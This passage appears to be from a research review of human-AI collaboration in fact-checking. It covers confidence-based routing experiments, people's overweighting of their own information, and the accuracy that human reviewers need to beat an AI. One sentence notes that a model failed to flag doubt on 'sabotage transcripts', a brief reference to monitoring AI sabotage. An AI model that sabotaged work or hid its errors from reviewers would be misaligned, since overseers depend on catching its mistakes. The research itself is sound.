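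In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Their accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was more confident. When the AI was unsure (0.5), they were right 62% of the time.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table compares their accuracy with the predictions from the first stage.

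| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest alone | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues' best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone (p < 0.001). This matches the gain Google DeepMind first obtained by giving people only the cases its AI was uncertain about. Agarwal and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that routing works, because they chose their threshold in the first stage and tested it with new people in the second.

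Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). This makes sense because a probability close to 0.5 carries little information. The result does not apply to search results or quotations, which the experiment did not test. These can help someone judge a statement even when the AI is unsure what to conclude from them.

People working alone did 1.6 points better than the method predicted. The method does not account for the fact that statements on which the AI was confident were probably easier for people too. The ranking of the policies was still close to the prediction.

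The participants were also easy for the AI to outperform. Someone who called every statement true would have been right 65.4% of the time, and people working alone scored only 3.5 percentage points higher. Skilled fact-checkers might do better than the AI on a wider range of cases, and the best policy would then send more cases to them.

### Too much trust in oneself

A perfectly rational person who saw the AI's probability would do at least as well on average as if they had simply followed it. The participants did worse than that when the AI was confident, so they must have given its probability too little weight. They may have distrusted the AI or trusted their own information too much.

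To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues compared how strongly people's final probabilities responded to the AI's assessment and to their own information. They inferred the quality of people's own information from those who had judged statements without seeing an assessment. In a simplified version of their model,

log-odds of final judgement = 0.8 × log-odds from the AI + 1.6 × log-odds from own information

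where a rational person with independent information would give both a weight of 1. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. The AI's assessment makes a statement three times as likely to be true as false, and a person's own search makes it twice as likely to be false as true. She should conclude that it is probably true, by odds of 3 to 2. But with these weights, the AI's odds shrink to about 2.4 to 1 and her own grow to about 3 to 1, so she calls the statement false.

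Correcting the excessive weight participants gave their own information would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the low weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Statements that participants were certain were false turned out to be true 29% of the time, which is further evidence of overconfidence.

Professionals may differ from amateurs. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other colleagues estimated that radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.87 to their own information, which suggests that they mainly distrusted the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but are wary of outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. Two studies of different tasks are not enough to establish this. The difference matters for raters because training them to be less sure of themselves would help only if they overrate themselves,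 as the amateurs did.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. But the reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of their own information, so it explains little of their failure to match the AI.

### Too little weight and overreliance at once

These people gave the AI too little weight, while people in many other experiments relied on its wrong answers. Both findings can be true because researchers measure them on different cases. In a hypothetical example, an AI assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 verdicts, and 90 are correct.

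| Correct judgements | AI right (90) | AI wrong (10) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Person with AI | 80 | 3 | 83 |
| AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |

This person overrelied on the AI, because she followed it to two wrong answers on questions she would have gotten right alone. She also rejected ten of its correct verdicts, and would have scored 90 if she had always followed it. She relied on the AI less than its accuracy warranted, but still followed it on seven of its ten errors. To correct one problem without making the other worse, she would have to learn to tell when the AI is wrong.

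What people saw may also explain some of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants a plain number instead of a fluent explanation, and the participants could search the web. People who can search may find something that seems to contradict the AI and give that evidence too much weight. Si and colleagues' participants were not supposed to look anything up, so they often had little information of their own to overrate.

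Feedback did not prevent either problem in this experiment. Participants learned the truth after every statement and still did worse than the AI when it was confident. This is evidence against a simple version of Berger and colleagues' argument, although 30 or 40 statements may be too few for participants to learn from.

### As the AI improves

Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in mid-2026. With web search, Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. But this policy would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone, because people would do only slightly better than Sol on most of the statements they received.

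If people judged every statement and saw Sol's probability each time, accuracy would be 83.0%, or 3.4 points below Sol's alone. The same policy with GPT-4o would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested.

Wrong labels also make the figures less certain. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the label and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. If this holds for all its apparent errors, Sol's accuracy is closer to 95%, though a sample of 20 makes this estimate very uncertain. Wrong labels would also make Sol's confident answers look less reliable than they are, so the best policy might send people fewer statements than predicted.

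When the AI is 95% accurate, people who review its answers can easily do more harm than good. In 1,000 answers, the AI makes 50 errors, and people who fix 30% of them correct 15. To do better than the AI alone, they must spoil fewer than 15 of the 950 right answers, which means keeping more than 98.4% of them. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers people must keep if they fix 30% of errors | If they fix 60% of errors |
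|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87.1% | 74.3% |
| 80% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

In the fact-checking experiments, people who saw explanations kept 86% or 87% of the AI's right verdicts. They would probably keep more if the AI were seldom wrong, but they might then accept more of its errors too. A better AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Fixing 30% of them could therefore become more difficult at the same time as people need to keep almost every right answer.

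### When people can still add value

These thresholds assume that people review every answer. With routing by confidence, people review only the answers the AI is uncertain about, and the thresholds fall if the AI's errors cluster there. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 answers and marks 100 as uncertain, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. If people review those 100 and fix 60% of the errors, they correct 24 answers, so the team beats the AI alone if they keep more than 60% of the right answers in the group. If they reviewed all 1,000 and fixed errors at the same rate, they would need to keep more than 96.8% of the right answers. Google DeepMind's 91.3% result depended on this kind of clustering.

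Clustering helps only if people are better than the AI at these cases and the AI signals doubt where it is likely to be wrong, which GPT-5-mini failed to do on the sabotage transcripts. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested cases unlike those in the AI's training data, where people might be expected to do better. People with AI did not beat the AI alone on such cases in any of three tasks.

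Average accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth keeping people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very costly errors. Suppose missing an AI error costs k times as much as spoiling a right answer. People then add value when

k(1 − p)w > p(1 − r)

If the AI is 95% accurate and people fix 30% of its errors, a k of 10 lowers the share of its right answers they must keep from 98.4% to 84.2%. A security reviewer might meet this lower threshold even if she often flagged safe code. But she would have to catch the dangerous errors in particular, and average values of w don't show whether people do that.

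Law, ethics or public opinion may also require a person to decide. In that case, the relevant comparison is between people with the AI and people alone. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points, and a display with only three levels worked just as well. Showing "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" may therefore be enough, although the experiment tested three numbers, not these words.

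People also need to check how accurate the AI is before its work can be automated. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o's probabilities only because human annotators had already labelled the statements. A developer who wants to automate the cases where the AI is confident needs a similar labelled sample, and a new one when the cases change. Annotators should not see the AI's verdicts before labelling, because the verdicts may sway their labels and lead the developer to automate cases that should have gone to a person.
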